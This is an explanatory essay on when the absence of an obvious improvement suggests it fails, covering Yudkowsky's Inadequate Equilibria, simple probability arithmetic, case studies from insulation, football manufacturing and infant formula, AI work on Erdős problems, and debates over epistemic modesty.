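# "If it were easy, someone would have done it": when to expect that obvious improvements are already taken

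## What the inference says and how strong it is

The exhausted-easy-wins heuristic is the inference from "nobody has done this" to "it probably doesn't work or isn't easy". Its everyday form is the saying "if it were easy, someone would have done it", which people raise against business ideas, medical treatments, policy reforms and research projects. In a joke economists tell, two economists are walking down a street when one points out a $20 bill on the ground. The other says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already.

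Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when a person can expect to do better than experts and institutions, sets the joke in two places. On a quiet street, the second economist is being silly. Yudkowsky asked twenty youngish people whether they had ever found a $20 bill on the street, and five had, one of them twice. On the floor of Grand Central Station in New York, a bill that has lain in plain view for several hours is probably fake or glued down. The difference is how many people have walked past who wanted $20 and could have taken it.

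The stock market is an extreme version of the station example. Economists call a market efficient when you cannot use what you know to predict its average price changes, apart from the ordinary return for holding something risky. If a trader learns that a share selling at $100 is worth $110, the trader buys, the buying pushes the price up, and the next person to learn the same fact has nothing left to gain. Prices still jump around and some people still get rich, but not by a method they could have known in advance would work. Yudkowsky argues that this process is so thorough for large American shares because firms hire physics PhDs and pay them more for beating the market, results come back quickly, and thousands of traders can each correct an error without asking permission. So if an uncle reports that he tripled his money last year with a simple strategy, the right guess is luck or a hidden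 risk.

That mechanism depends little on there being a price. It needs people who would notice a gain, want it and be able to take it, and whose taking it leaves less for the next person. Founders looking for a company to start fit this description fairly well, as do scientists looking for a publishable result. G. K. Chesterton advised reformers not to clear away a fence until they knew why someone had put it up. In "Chesterton's Absence of a Fence", Yudkowsky reverses the advice, saying that someone about to build a fence in an empty field should first ask why nobody has built one. Sometimes the fence would be useless, and sometimes nobody who could build it would gain by doing so. The second case is possible because a system can be inexploitable (you can't knowingly get much more out of it than others do) and still do its job badly.

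### The arithmetic

How much should the empty field count against the fence? The numbers that follow are an illustration, not an estimate for any real field. Let p be the prior probability that a good-looking idea works, before you take into account that nobody has done it. Let u be the chance that an idea which does work would still be undone today. Assume that ideas which don't work always stay undone, either because nobody tries them or because those who try give up. Then

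P(works | undone) = pu / (pu + 1 − p).

Counting cases gives the same result. If p is 10%, then out of 1,000 good-looking ideas, 100 work and 900 don't. If u is 50%, other people have already taken 50 of the working ideas, leaving 50 among the 900 that don't work. The chance that an undone idea works is therefore 50 in 950, or 5.3%. The last column of the table uses the same figures for a trial that costs $600, which is what Yudkowsky paid for extra lighting to test as a treatment for his wife's winter depression.

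| Chance u that a working idea is still undone | Chance that an undone idea works | Benefit at which a $600 trial breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | about $541,000 |
| 50% | 5.3% | $11,400 |
| 90% | 9.1% | $6,600 |
| 100% | 10% | $6,000 |

In the first row the heuristic is crushing, and in the third it hardly matters. But no value of u brings the answer above 10%. In terms of odds, the fact that an idea is undone multiplies the odds that it works by u, and u is never more than 1. Evidence that a field is asleep, or that its incentives are broken, can therefore remove the penalty for being undone. It can't make the idea any better than it looked in the first place. (There is one exception. In a field that takes up bad ideas more readily than good ones, finding an idea undone counts slightly in its favour, and the assumption about failures rules that case out.)

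The break-even column is the cost divided by the probability. At 5.3%, a $600 trial is worth running if success would bring more than $11,400. This assumes that the trial is decisive and that the person running it is indifferent to risk. The $600 is lost nineteen times in twenty, so someone who can't afford to lose it should require a larger payoff.

The value of u depends on who has been looking. Suppose that n people search independently and that each has a 1% chance of finding the gain and taking it. The probability that the gain is still there after all of them have searched is 0.99 to the power n. That is 90% after ten searchers, about half after 69, and 0.7% after 500. The quiet street and the railway station differ in n, which the second economist in the joke doesn't consider.

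This result depends heavily on the searchers being independent. If there is an even chance that all 500 share a blind spot, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook or because no employer would reward any of them for the result, a real gain would remain untaken a little over 50% of the time. The chance that the undone idea works then rises from under 0.1% back to 5.3%. The fact that none of the 500 has taken the gain is then only weak evidence against the idea, so the number of searchers is a poor basis for estimating u.

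The number of searchers also depends on how many people believe the heuristic. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) makes this point about markets. Gathering information costs money. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn that money back, so nobody would gather information and prices would stop reflecting it. In the paper's model, the market settles where prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, and the remaining errors are just large enough to pay for the search. Similarly, if everyone trusted the heuristic, nobody would search for improvements, u would drift towards 100%, and the heuristic would become false. It can only be roughly true, and only because some people ignore it. When those people search for profit, they mostly leave behind gains that cost about as much to find as they are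 worth.

All this concerns u, and the blogger nostalgebraist objected to *Inadequate Equilibria* for that reason. Yudkowsky's analysis of institutions helps a reader estimate how likely it is that society would have left a good idea undone. But a reader who is deciding what to do needs the chance that an undone idea is good, which can't be worked out without p. People have to choose among ideas that look good, and testing each one takes effort. Even if there are many good untried ideas, they may still be a tiny fraction of the ones that look good.

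Two invented fields show how large this effect can be. In the first, institutions leave 90% of working ideas undone, but only 1% of good-looking ideas work, so an undone one has a 0.9% chance of working. In the second, institutions leave only 20% of working ideas undone, but half of all good-looking ideas work, so an undone one has a 17% chance. Someone who looked for ideas where institutions are worst would choose the first field, where the chance of finding one that works is much lower.

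Yudkowsky warns readers that they usually can't profit from a better way of doing things, and advises them to scan widely and wait for the rare exception. Nostalgebraist replies that people already do this. By the time an idea "looks good" to someone, they have asked whether they have an edge and whether the existing work is bad, and the open question is what fraction of the ideas that pass this filter turn out to work. The objection seems right. Thinking harder about institutions won't tell us that fraction, which has to come from a record of similar ideas that somebody tested.

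### A gain that was not there

Home insulation has such a record. Engineering calculations have long implied that most households pass up money they could save by insulating their homes and replacing old furnaces. Economists call this the energy efficiency gap and can readily explain it: people don't read their bills closely, can't borrow the money, or rent from landlords who don't pay for the heating. In the terms above, everyone had good reason to think u was high.

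Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested whether the gain was real. They studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, through which the US government pays for retrofits in low-income homes, using a sample of about 30,000 Michigan households. They encouraged some of the households, chosen at random, to apply, with visits, phone calls and help with the forms. Take-up rose from under 1% to about 6%. Because the choice was random, the difference in energy use between the encouraged households and the rest shows how the retrofits affected the homes that signed up as a result of the encouragement.

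The retrofits saved energy, but they cost about twice as much as that energy was worth, and the engineering models had projected more than three times the actual savings. The researchers checked whether families had used the cheaper heat to keep their homes warmer, which would have explained the shortfall, and found no significant rise in indoor temperature. Even with the benefit of lower emissions included, the average return was about −7.8% a year.

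A reader who had studied the reasons for neglect would have correctly expected households to neglect the insulation, but would have been wrong about its value, because the error was in p. The result covers one package of measures in low-income homes in one state, and some items in the package may have paid for themselves. The households paid nothing for the work, however, so they could have had a lower bill for free, and about 94% of them still didn't take the offer after all the encouragement. Perhaps the paperwork and disruption outweighed the savings, or some households thought a free retrofit sounded too good to be true.

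### Problems that stayed open because nobody looked

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a proof settles whether an idea worked. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to collect them and record which were still open. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues spent one week running an agent built on Google's Gemini model on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

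The agent's own checking step cut the 700 answers to 212 that might be correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a reading of the question that Erdős can't have meant. For five of the remaining 13, the agent had found a published solution, and for four more it had worked out a solution that people later located in the literature. Only four were new, and two of those answered just one part of a problem.

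Feng and colleagues attribute the open status of these problems to "obscurity rather than difficulty". Their experts judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that the right specialist could easily have resolved any of the 13, with perhaps one exception. On this site, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional had searched for a published answer and not found it, not that anyone had tried to solve the problem. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports a similar warning from Tao, who keeps a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems, that a problem open for fifty years has not necessarily had fifty years of work put into it.

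The 13 problems are 1.9% of the 700, and the four new solutions are 0.6%. Both figures are lower bounds on the share of easy problems, since an agent's failure doesn't prove that a problem is hard. They also estimate the quantity nostalgebraist asked for, the chance that an undone thing is doable, in a place where hardly anyone had looked, and the estimates are small. In nine of the 13 cases, the heuristic went wrong at its first step, because somebody had already solved the problem. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of the problems, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had posed it.

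That pattern held for some months. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that in autumn 2025 Sawhney and Sellke used an OpenAI model to find published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved. By February 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column, mostly by searching the literature. The latest count, from a snapshot of 17 October 2026 charted in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, is 576 resolved problems out of 1,221. It doesn't separate what AI solved from what people solved.

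A raw count also doesn't separate problems that were always easy from problems that became easy when a new kind of searcher arrived. Bloom makes that distinction in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He describes many of the problems that AI had solved as obscure and forgotten, with answers that slightly modified well-known techniques, but sets apart three famous problems with a long history of papers and partial results. One is the unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that nobody had successfully applied that field to the question before.

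To measure the harder kind, Bloom picked 68 conjectures for interest and apparent difficulty from the 652 problems then open, and he and Adamczewski gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra settled five, for over $220,000 in all. It settled one of these, about colouring infinite graphs, in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271 each, and the argument is elementary. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected the opposite answer. Mathematicians had likewise generally believed the unit distance conjecture. If most of a field is trying to prove something false, its searchers share a blind spot, and arithmetic that treats their searches as independent no longer holds. That can't be the whole explanation, because Astra proved three of the five conjectures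 as stated.

Whether a task is easy, then, depends on who is searching. A blog post on John D. Cook's website, *If it were easy …*, points out that the saying is much less convincing with two words added: "If it were easy for you, someone would have done it." When a new kind of searcher appears, the failures of the old kind are weak evidence about what it will find, and n starts again from zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from across mathematics, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of the 372 that were fully solved at 63%, or about 6% of all the problems posed. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro tier, but that average leaves out the thousands of problems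 on which the model made no progress.

The heuristic can affect AI models too. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who solved several Erdős problems with public models, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. Quanta Magazine reports that they got further with prompts that made the problem sound easier than it was.

Each sweep also strengthens the heuristic for the problems that remain unsolved. Astra never settled 63 of the hard conjectures, although Adamczewski and Bloom had it attempt 56 of those two to five times each, for a total of 172 completed attempts. For those 56, "open" now means that a capable searcher has tried and failed to settle them, which nobody could have said of most of the list in 2025.

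## Why some easy gains are left in place

A capable person can see a gain and still leave it alone if taking it would bring them nothing. Much of *Inadequate Equilibria* is about when this happens. Yudkowsky starts by separating three claims that people treat as one when they say somebody would already have done it.

For a price to be efficient, as the prices of large American shares roughly are, people need to be able to bet in both directions. Traders can buy a share they think is too cheap or sell short one they think is too expensive, which means borrowing the share and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price.

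Nobody can borrow a house and sell it to bet that its price will fall. Yudkowsky imagines a town, Boomville, with 10,000 houses for sale. There are 20,000 buyers who believe that prices can only rise, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who expect the local oil business to collapse. The managers can only refuse to buy, so the optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. Prices end up predictably too high, and an outsider can't profit from knowing this, so the market is inefficient but inexploitable. Underpricing is less likely to last, because any investor could buy an underpriced house. A buyer in Boomville should therefore take seriously a suspicion that a house is overpriced, and be wary of an apparent bargain.

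Fees and limits can also leave easy gains in place. During the 2016 US election, one betting market put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60% and a larger one put it at 80%. Yudkowsky calculated that if he bought at the lower price, with his bet capped at $850, he could expect to make little more than $30 after fees and taxes.

Adequacy is relative to a rate of exchange, such as lives saved per dollar. A health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if no opportunity that good is left unused. Yudkowsky's example of failure is infections from central lines, the tubes that hospitals place in large veins. By his figures, these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist that included washing your hands before touching the line cut infections by half or more. Hospitals took years to adopt such precautions widely, and infections then fell by 43%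 nationwide. According to a footnote, this was probably partly because the Affordable Care Act had tied federal payments to reducing these infections.

### Why one altruist is sometimes not enough

Yudkowsky uses a toy model of research to show how a field full of clever people can miss something obvious. In the model, a project needs a researcher to do it and a funder to pay for it. Researchers want citations, and some researcher will take any visible project that yields at least two per workday, such as 80 citations for 40 days' work. Funders want prestige, measured in "microHawkings", each a millionth of the prestige of having one's name appear beside Stephen Hawking's. If some funder will always pay $50,000 for that appearance, funders will take any project that yields at least 20 microHawkings per dollar.

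Suppose every project that promises enough citations and enough prestige gets done. A project that would produce 1,000 years of healthy life per dollar, but few citations and no prestige, would still be left undone, even though nobody had misjudged it.

If the funders care about health and only the researchers' incentives are wrong, a single researcher who is willing to give up citations can get funding for the project and do it. A second such researcher can take the next best project, perhaps one that yields 500 years of healthy life per dollar, and the field improves with each one who joins. If the funders also want prestige, such a researcher can't find anyone to pay for the work, and a lone altruistic funder can't find anyone qualified to do it.

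The second fault makes repair much less likely. Suppose one researcher in 100 is an altruist. A field of several hundred researchers will then contain a few, which is enough to repair a single fault. But if one funder in 100 is also an altruist, and researchers and funders meet at random, only one meeting in 10,000 will bring two altruists together. They can improve those odds by looking for each other, but Yudkowsky doubts that academia makes this easy, since nobody has put much effort into matching researchers with funders.

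The people in this model are working as hard as they can. Journals have more submissions than space and funders have more applicants than money, so there is no free energy, meaning no gain that the participants want and could still take. Yudkowsky uses the term "Free Energy Fallacy" for the mistake of seeing a system do its official job badly and concluding that someone who did the job well could take it over. He compares this to a system that is supposed to cook omelettes but cooks terrible ones. A newcomer with a better recipe still has to compete for journal space and grants with people who have devoted their careers to winning them. The recipe helps little with that, so he expects the newcomer to have more luck cooking at home.

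### Three causes and one infant formula

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups, and admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary.

Sometimes the people who decide don't benefit from deciding well. Until the payment rules changed, a hospital manager gained little from fewer infected tubes.

Sometimes a person knows something useful but can't prove it to those who need it. Economists illustrate this with used cars. The owner of a sound car worth $10,000 can't prove that it has no hidden faults, so buyers offer only $8,000. Some owners of sound cars then decide not to sell, so the average car on sale gets worse and offers fall further. Yudkowsky thinks public warnings have a similar problem, because so many people demand attention for their causes that someone with a true and urgent warning sounds like the rest.

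The cause he stresses most is a bad Nash equilibrium, where everybody would be better off if they all switched together but nobody gains by switching alone. Buyers and sellers use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because the other group is already there, and a better site would start without either group. Prestigious journals keep their position in the same way. Universities hire people who publish in them, so ambitious people send them their best work.

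His main case combines all three. Some babies can't digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver disease. The book cites a trial in babies whose livers were already damaged. Of 42 who received fish oil, three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of 49 who received soybean oil, 12 died and six needed transplants. So about 10% of the fish-oil group died or needed a transplant, compared with 37% of the soybean-oil group. Yet the fish-oil product, Omegaven, still lacked approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

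In Yudkowsky's account, no scientist would have built a career on the large trial that could settle the matter, because journals and funders reward discoveries more than replications. Doctors who used an unapproved product risked losing their jobs, and hospitals that kept them risked lawsuits. People who understood the chemistry of fats couldn't get the public to listen. Yudkowsky also tests a simpler, more cynical explanation, that parents don't care much about newborns. Some parents drove for hours every month to collect Omegaven from Boston Children's Hospital, which is evidence against that explanation. The check matters because, he warns, anyone who is a little less careful can invent a story of inadequacy about almost anything.

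The FDA approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018, the year after the book came out. According to Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018), Texas Children's Hospital had treated nearly 300 babies with it over a decade. The manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, dates compassionate use in the United States to 2007 in *CMS Assigns HCPCS Level II Code for Omegaven*. So the book was wrong to say that only the Boston hospital could provide it in 2012, although it was still hard to get.

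The approval was also narrower than a reader of the book would expect. In AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), FDA staff explain that they relied on two single-centre studies that compared treated children with records of earlier patients on soybean oil. Neither study could show that Omegaven was better, or even no worse. The FDA approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had the liver disease. A follow-up study was to look for harm from a lack of essential fats.

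The 2023 label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, reports that the earlier patients could receive up to 3 grams of fat per kilogram a day, compared with 1 gram for the children on Omegaven. A difference between the groups might therefore come from the amount of fat as well as the kind. The treated children's bilirubin, a marker of the disease, took a median of about six weeks to fall below the level that defines the disease. But the FDA states that nobody has shown that this improvement results from the balance of omega-6 and omega-3 fats, which was Yudkowsky's explanation, or that Omegaven prevents the disease. The fish oil may well have saved lives, but Yudkowsky was more certain about why than the evidence justified. The evidence was thin partly because nobody had run the large trial, as his theory about neglected improvements would predict.

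### One obstinate person

In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praises the book's analysis but doubts that it is needed to explain most failures. He estimates that in about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, a single person could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. He doesn't think he or his friends would have done the same in that job.

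This is one man's estimate from memory, and someone at the counter can't easily see why an organisation keeps an obstinate official there. Whether the obstacle is one person or broken incentives does affect what to do next. If one person blocks an improvement, a complaint to the right superior may be enough, and giving up because "the incentives are broken" would be a mistake. But the distinction hardly matters when judging whether an unused idea would work, since good ideas go unused in either case.

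The formula case may have had such a bottleneck. Douglas Knight, a commenter on Aaronson's review, argues that the biggest problem was probably the manufacturer's decision not to seek American approval. That could have been one executive's obstinacy, but a bad incentive could also explain it. According to the book, about a thousand American babies are born with short bowel syndrome each year, and two thirds of them develop the liver disease. With fewer than 700 such patients a year, a company has little reason to pay for an application.

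### Testing the incentive explanation

An experiment in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes 30 million footballs a year, comes closer to a test than stories like these, which are told after the fact. Workers there use a metal die to cut a standard ball's 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels from sheets of artificial leather. Pentagons don't fit together neatly, and cutters were wasting more than a fifth of each sheet. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, first offered a consultant $4,125 to develop an improvement, but he couldn't find one. One of the researchers then noticed a different cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and an architect designed a die that cut about 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of about 250. The researchers later learned that the pattern was in a 1990 mathematics paper and on Wikipedia's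 page about pentagons.

The net saving was about 0.8% of costs for the median firm, which is significant in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The median firm would recover the cost of switching in 43 days, or 22 if it got the die free. In May 2012 the researchers gave the die and a demonstration to 35 firms chosen at random. They gave 18 others $300 in cash and 79 nothing. They expected the die to catch on so quickly that they could study how it spread. Fifteen months later, five of the 35 firms had used it to make more than 1,000 balls, and so had one of the firms that received nothing.

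Of 18 firms that explained why they hadn't adopted the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least at first, and the savings on leather went to the owner. Some cutters therefore misled their employers. One told the researchers privately that he got 10 to 12 extra pieces per sheet, but told the owner it was "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The one firm that had adopted the die without a gift was among the largest in the city, and it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus.

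In September 2013 the researchers split the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. At 15 of them, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die. The other 16 got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. In each set, 13 firms hadn't yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 with the bonus offer had adopted it, and none of the other 13 had. The median firm stood to save about $413 a month with the die, so if it had paid the $270 in bonuses itself, it could have recovered the money within a month.

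The numbers are small, and the researchers also explained the conflict of interest to the owners in the bonus group, so the bonus may not account for the whole effect. Eight of those 13 firms still hadn't adopted after six months. Still, this is much better evidence than a plausible story about incentives, because Atkin and colleagues measured the gain before changing the incentive. It also shows two of Yudkowsky's causes reinforcing each other, because the cutters lost by the change and the owners relied on them to judge it. It is less clear why the owners didn't just change the pay. Perhaps it never occurred to them, or renegotiating wages seemed more trouble than 0.8% was worth.

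### The central bank and the light bulbs

The book opens with two cases in which Yudkowsky backed his own judgement, and later evidence bears on both.

Yudkowsky argued that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. He attributes the Bank's uncorrected error to incentives. Only its governors could change the policy, and they earned no bonus if the economy did better. Investors who saw the error had already allowed for it in share prices, so they couldn't profit by correcting it. In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and strong pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, the Bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3%, and concludes that a lack of money had been holding it that far below capacity.

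Readers objected when he posted the chapter online, because Japan's working-age population was shrinking, which makes total output a poor measure of policy. One reader calculated that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, against 2.0% in the United States, and that Japanese unemployment never rose above 5.6%. The growth gap compounds to about 9% over fifteen years. That is a large loss if monetary policy caused all of it, which nobody has shown, but it is much smaller than the picture of a stagnant country suggests.

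One year's growth is also weaker evidence than he suggests. Japan's economy had also grown in 2012, and it barely grew in 2014, when the government raised the consumption tax. Kuroda aimed for 2% inflation within about two years. Excluding the effect of the tax rise, inflation stayed below that target until import prices jumped in 2022. The Bank's *Review of Monetary Policy from a Broad Perspective* (2024) concluded that the easing had supported the economy and helped to end deflation, but had raised prices less than the Bank first expected. Although the Bank was assessing its own policy, the record suggests that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the effect but too confident about its size. The record also fits Aaronson's view better than the book's more pessimistic passages, since one new governor with political backing changed the policy within weeks.

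The other case is the $600 lighting experiment, which Yudkowsky ran to treat his wife Brienne's severe winter depression. An hour a day in front of a lightbox hadn't helped her, but a stay in sunny Chile had, so Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light. He searched online, found no report that anyone had tried it, and put up 130 bright LED bulbs in their home. She was mostly well in the winter of 2015. The next winter, she spent most of her time under fewer lights and was only partly well, though still much better than before the experiment. The partial relapse fits the idea that the amount of light matters, but she was a single patient who knew what treatment she was receiving, so expectation or an easier year could also explain her improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably.

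Sandkühler and colleagues tested the idea in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (2022), a proof-of-concept trial with 62 patients. For four weeks, half spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home, and half sat for 30 minutes a day in front of a standard lightbox. Symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Because no group went untreated, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from light. Within the bright-room group, people with more light tended to improve more, but that was an exploratory finding.

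Five years after the book, medicine was still at the proof-of-concept stage, which supports Yudkowsky's guess that researchers had neglected the idea. The trial's result is milder than his story; it suggests that a bright room may work about as well as a lightbox and be more convenient for someone who doesn't want to sit still. But he had proposed bright rooms for people whom lightboxes hadn't helped, and the trial didn't single them out, so someone in Brienne's position would still have to buy the bulbs to find out whether they help.

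## Whether to trust your own judgement that others have missed something

Someone who decides that a system is inadequate may be wrong about that too. Hospitals do have bad incentives, but a crank with a cancer cure can also explain why doctors have bad incentives, and may sound just as plausible. In a milder case, Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of the Bank of Japan's error but too sure of its size.

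Modest epistemology, or modesty, is the view that you should give your own reasoning little or no more weight than that of your peers, and defer to experts. A modest person who thinks everyone else has missed something remembers how often people think this and are wrong. The later chapters of *Inadequate Equilibria* attack modesty, but other writers have defended it best.

### The case for deferring

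In *Philosophical Majoritarianism* (2007), the programmer Hal Finney proposed that on most questions the average opinion of humanity is a better guide than his own judgement. He drew a bell curve of opinions, with the truth somewhat off centre. The average is closer to the truth than any opinion on the opposite side of the curve, and closer than opinions that overshoot the truth by a wide margin. So fewer than half of people would do better by keeping their own opinion. Because people tend to be overconfident, they are bad at telling whether they belong to that minority. Finney concluded that you should start from the majority view and leave it only for very good reasons.

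The economist Robin Hanson responded with a list of questions in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*. Does the average include babies, or people who don't understand the question? What if it differs from the view of the obvious experts, or from the price in a busy betting market?

Gregory Lewis, who studies biological risks, avoids many of these problems by deferring to a narrower group. In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), he argues that your own conviction should count for no more than any one peer's, and that experts' views should usually count for much more. In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, and they disagree about whether a tree is an oak even after sharing all their reasons. Adam's credence (the probability he gives to the claim) is 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, who hasn't seen the tree, should settle on 0.6, because he has no reason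 to favour either of them. Over thousands of such disputes, he would make smaller errors by averaging their credences than by always siding with Adam. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equals, so Lewis thinks they should move to 0.6 as well. Adam shouldn't stay at 0.8 because the shape of the leaves still convinces him, since he already took the leaves into account in reaching 0.8 and would be counting them twice.

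Philosophers have argued about this step for about two decades. *Change My View?* (2026), a paper on online persuasion, summarises the two camps. Elga would give a disagreeing peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Kelly replies that you must also weigh the original reasons, and he makes his own charge of double counting. If Adam has already examined everything that Beatrice's opinion rests on, he says, adding her opinion counts that evidence again. Both charges seem fair. Beatrice's opinion adds no information about the leaves, but it is evidence that Adam may have misread them, and he can't get that evidence by looking again.

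The argument for averaging becomes stronger as the group grows. Suppose people guess how many sweets are in a jar, and their guesses scatter around the true number. The typical error of the average is one person's typical error divided by the square root of the number of people. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth. In Lewis's view, the case for deferring to experts doesn't depend on how many there are. He compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, you learn almost nothing more from the sundial. Philosophers call this preemption. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, explains that under preemption the expert's judgement replaces the layperson's reasoning, whereas the rival view treats the expert's judgement as one more piece of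 evidence.

People who reject an expert consensus usually point to something wrong with the experts. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" If economists have a poor record of prediction, an amateur needs a better one. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts the amateur's economics too. Even drug companies, whose incentives are notorious, find it easier to produce favourable evidence for a drug that works. An argument from incentives alone may explain why a hospital is wrong without giving any reason to think its critic is right.

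People can accept all of this and still think for themselves. In *Naming beliefs* (2008), Finney had already relayed Rolf Nelson's remark that there was no good term for what you would believe if you ignored everyone else's disagreement. Lewis calls this credence "by my lights" and separates it from credence "all things considered". Adam can report a credence of 0.8 by his own lights and still bet as if the probability were 0.6.

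Adam should normally tell other people his own impression, 0.8. Suppose that Beatrice's impression is 0.4, but she moves to 0.6 after hearing Adam's and reports only the 0.6. Charlie, whose impression is also 0.4, then averages the three numbers and gets 0.6. The average of their separate impressions is 0.53, and Charlie's figure is higher because he has counted Adam's impression one and a half times. The distinction between a person's own impression and their adjusted belief also answers the worry that a world of modest people would never discover anything. A researcher can spend years on an idea while believing that it is probably wrong, because someone has to check it. Lewis admits that many people may find this psychologically impossible.

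### Shared mistakes do not average out

The square-root rule assumes that people make their errors independently. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed what happens when they don't. If n judges are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors that correlate at ρ, the error of their average, as a share of one judge's error, is

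√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

| Judges | Error of the average, independent judges | Error of the average, correlation of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 57% |
| 100 | 10% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 50% |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.25, 100 judges are worth about four independent ones, and adding another 900 would help very little. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. The figure of 0.25 is only an illustration, and experts may also agree because they are right.

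The blogger Scott Alexander describes a real case of the same pattern in *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*. As researchers averaged guesses from more people, the error fell towards zero, but when they averaged repeated guesses by one person, it levelled off at about half the error of that person's first guess. Experts who trained in the same departments and apply to the same funders are somewhere between a crowd and one person guessing repeatedly.

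Shared incentives can have this effect even when each expert thinks carefully. If every doctor risks a lawsuit for departing from the standard treatment, a hundred doctors may all recommend it partly out of the same fear. If that fear biases their opinions by the same amount in the same direction, averaging the opinions removes none of the bias.

An ordinary member of the group should still prefer the group's average, which has half the error of a single judge. An outsider who is exactly as accurate as one expert but doesn't share the experts' errors is in a better position. The most accurate combination gives the outsider's opinion a weight of about 20% and the average of the 100 experts 80%. If the experts' errors were independent of each other, the outsider would get 1%, as Lewis's rule implies. A sound argument that the experts share a blind spot can therefore multiply a dissenter's weight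 by twenty, though the experts still get most of the weight. If the outsider's typical error is twice that of an expert, the outsider's weight falls from 20% to 6%.

Lewis accepts that independence matters. He also concedes that working out who copied whom and which group of experts a question belongs to starts to look like the inside view that modesty was supposed to replace.

### Using everything you know about yourself

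Yudkowsky's main reply is that modesty ignores evidence. If you have studied probability theory, practised estimating your own accuracy and seen your results improve, you should judge your accuracy by how accurate such people are, rather than by how accurate people are in general. Defenders of modesty answer that any crackpot could also give reasons for trusting his own methods.

Yudkowsky turns this answer into a principle that he calls Rule M. Under this rule, you must assume that you are as fallible as the average member of a very broad class of people, such as everyone who believes that they reason better than average. Most members of the class think that they are exceptions, but you must ignore everything that distinguishes you from the others.

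Under Rule M, a superintelligent AI should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient, because many people in psychiatric wards have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human, and so far all of them have been wrong. By the same rule, if a third of the people who believe they are awake are dreaming, you should think it 33% likely that you are asleep. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, he asked a defender of modesty, who had compared people's brains to radio receivers of equal standing, why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man replied, "Just no," which Yudkowsky took as an admission that the man trusted his own reasoning on at least one question.

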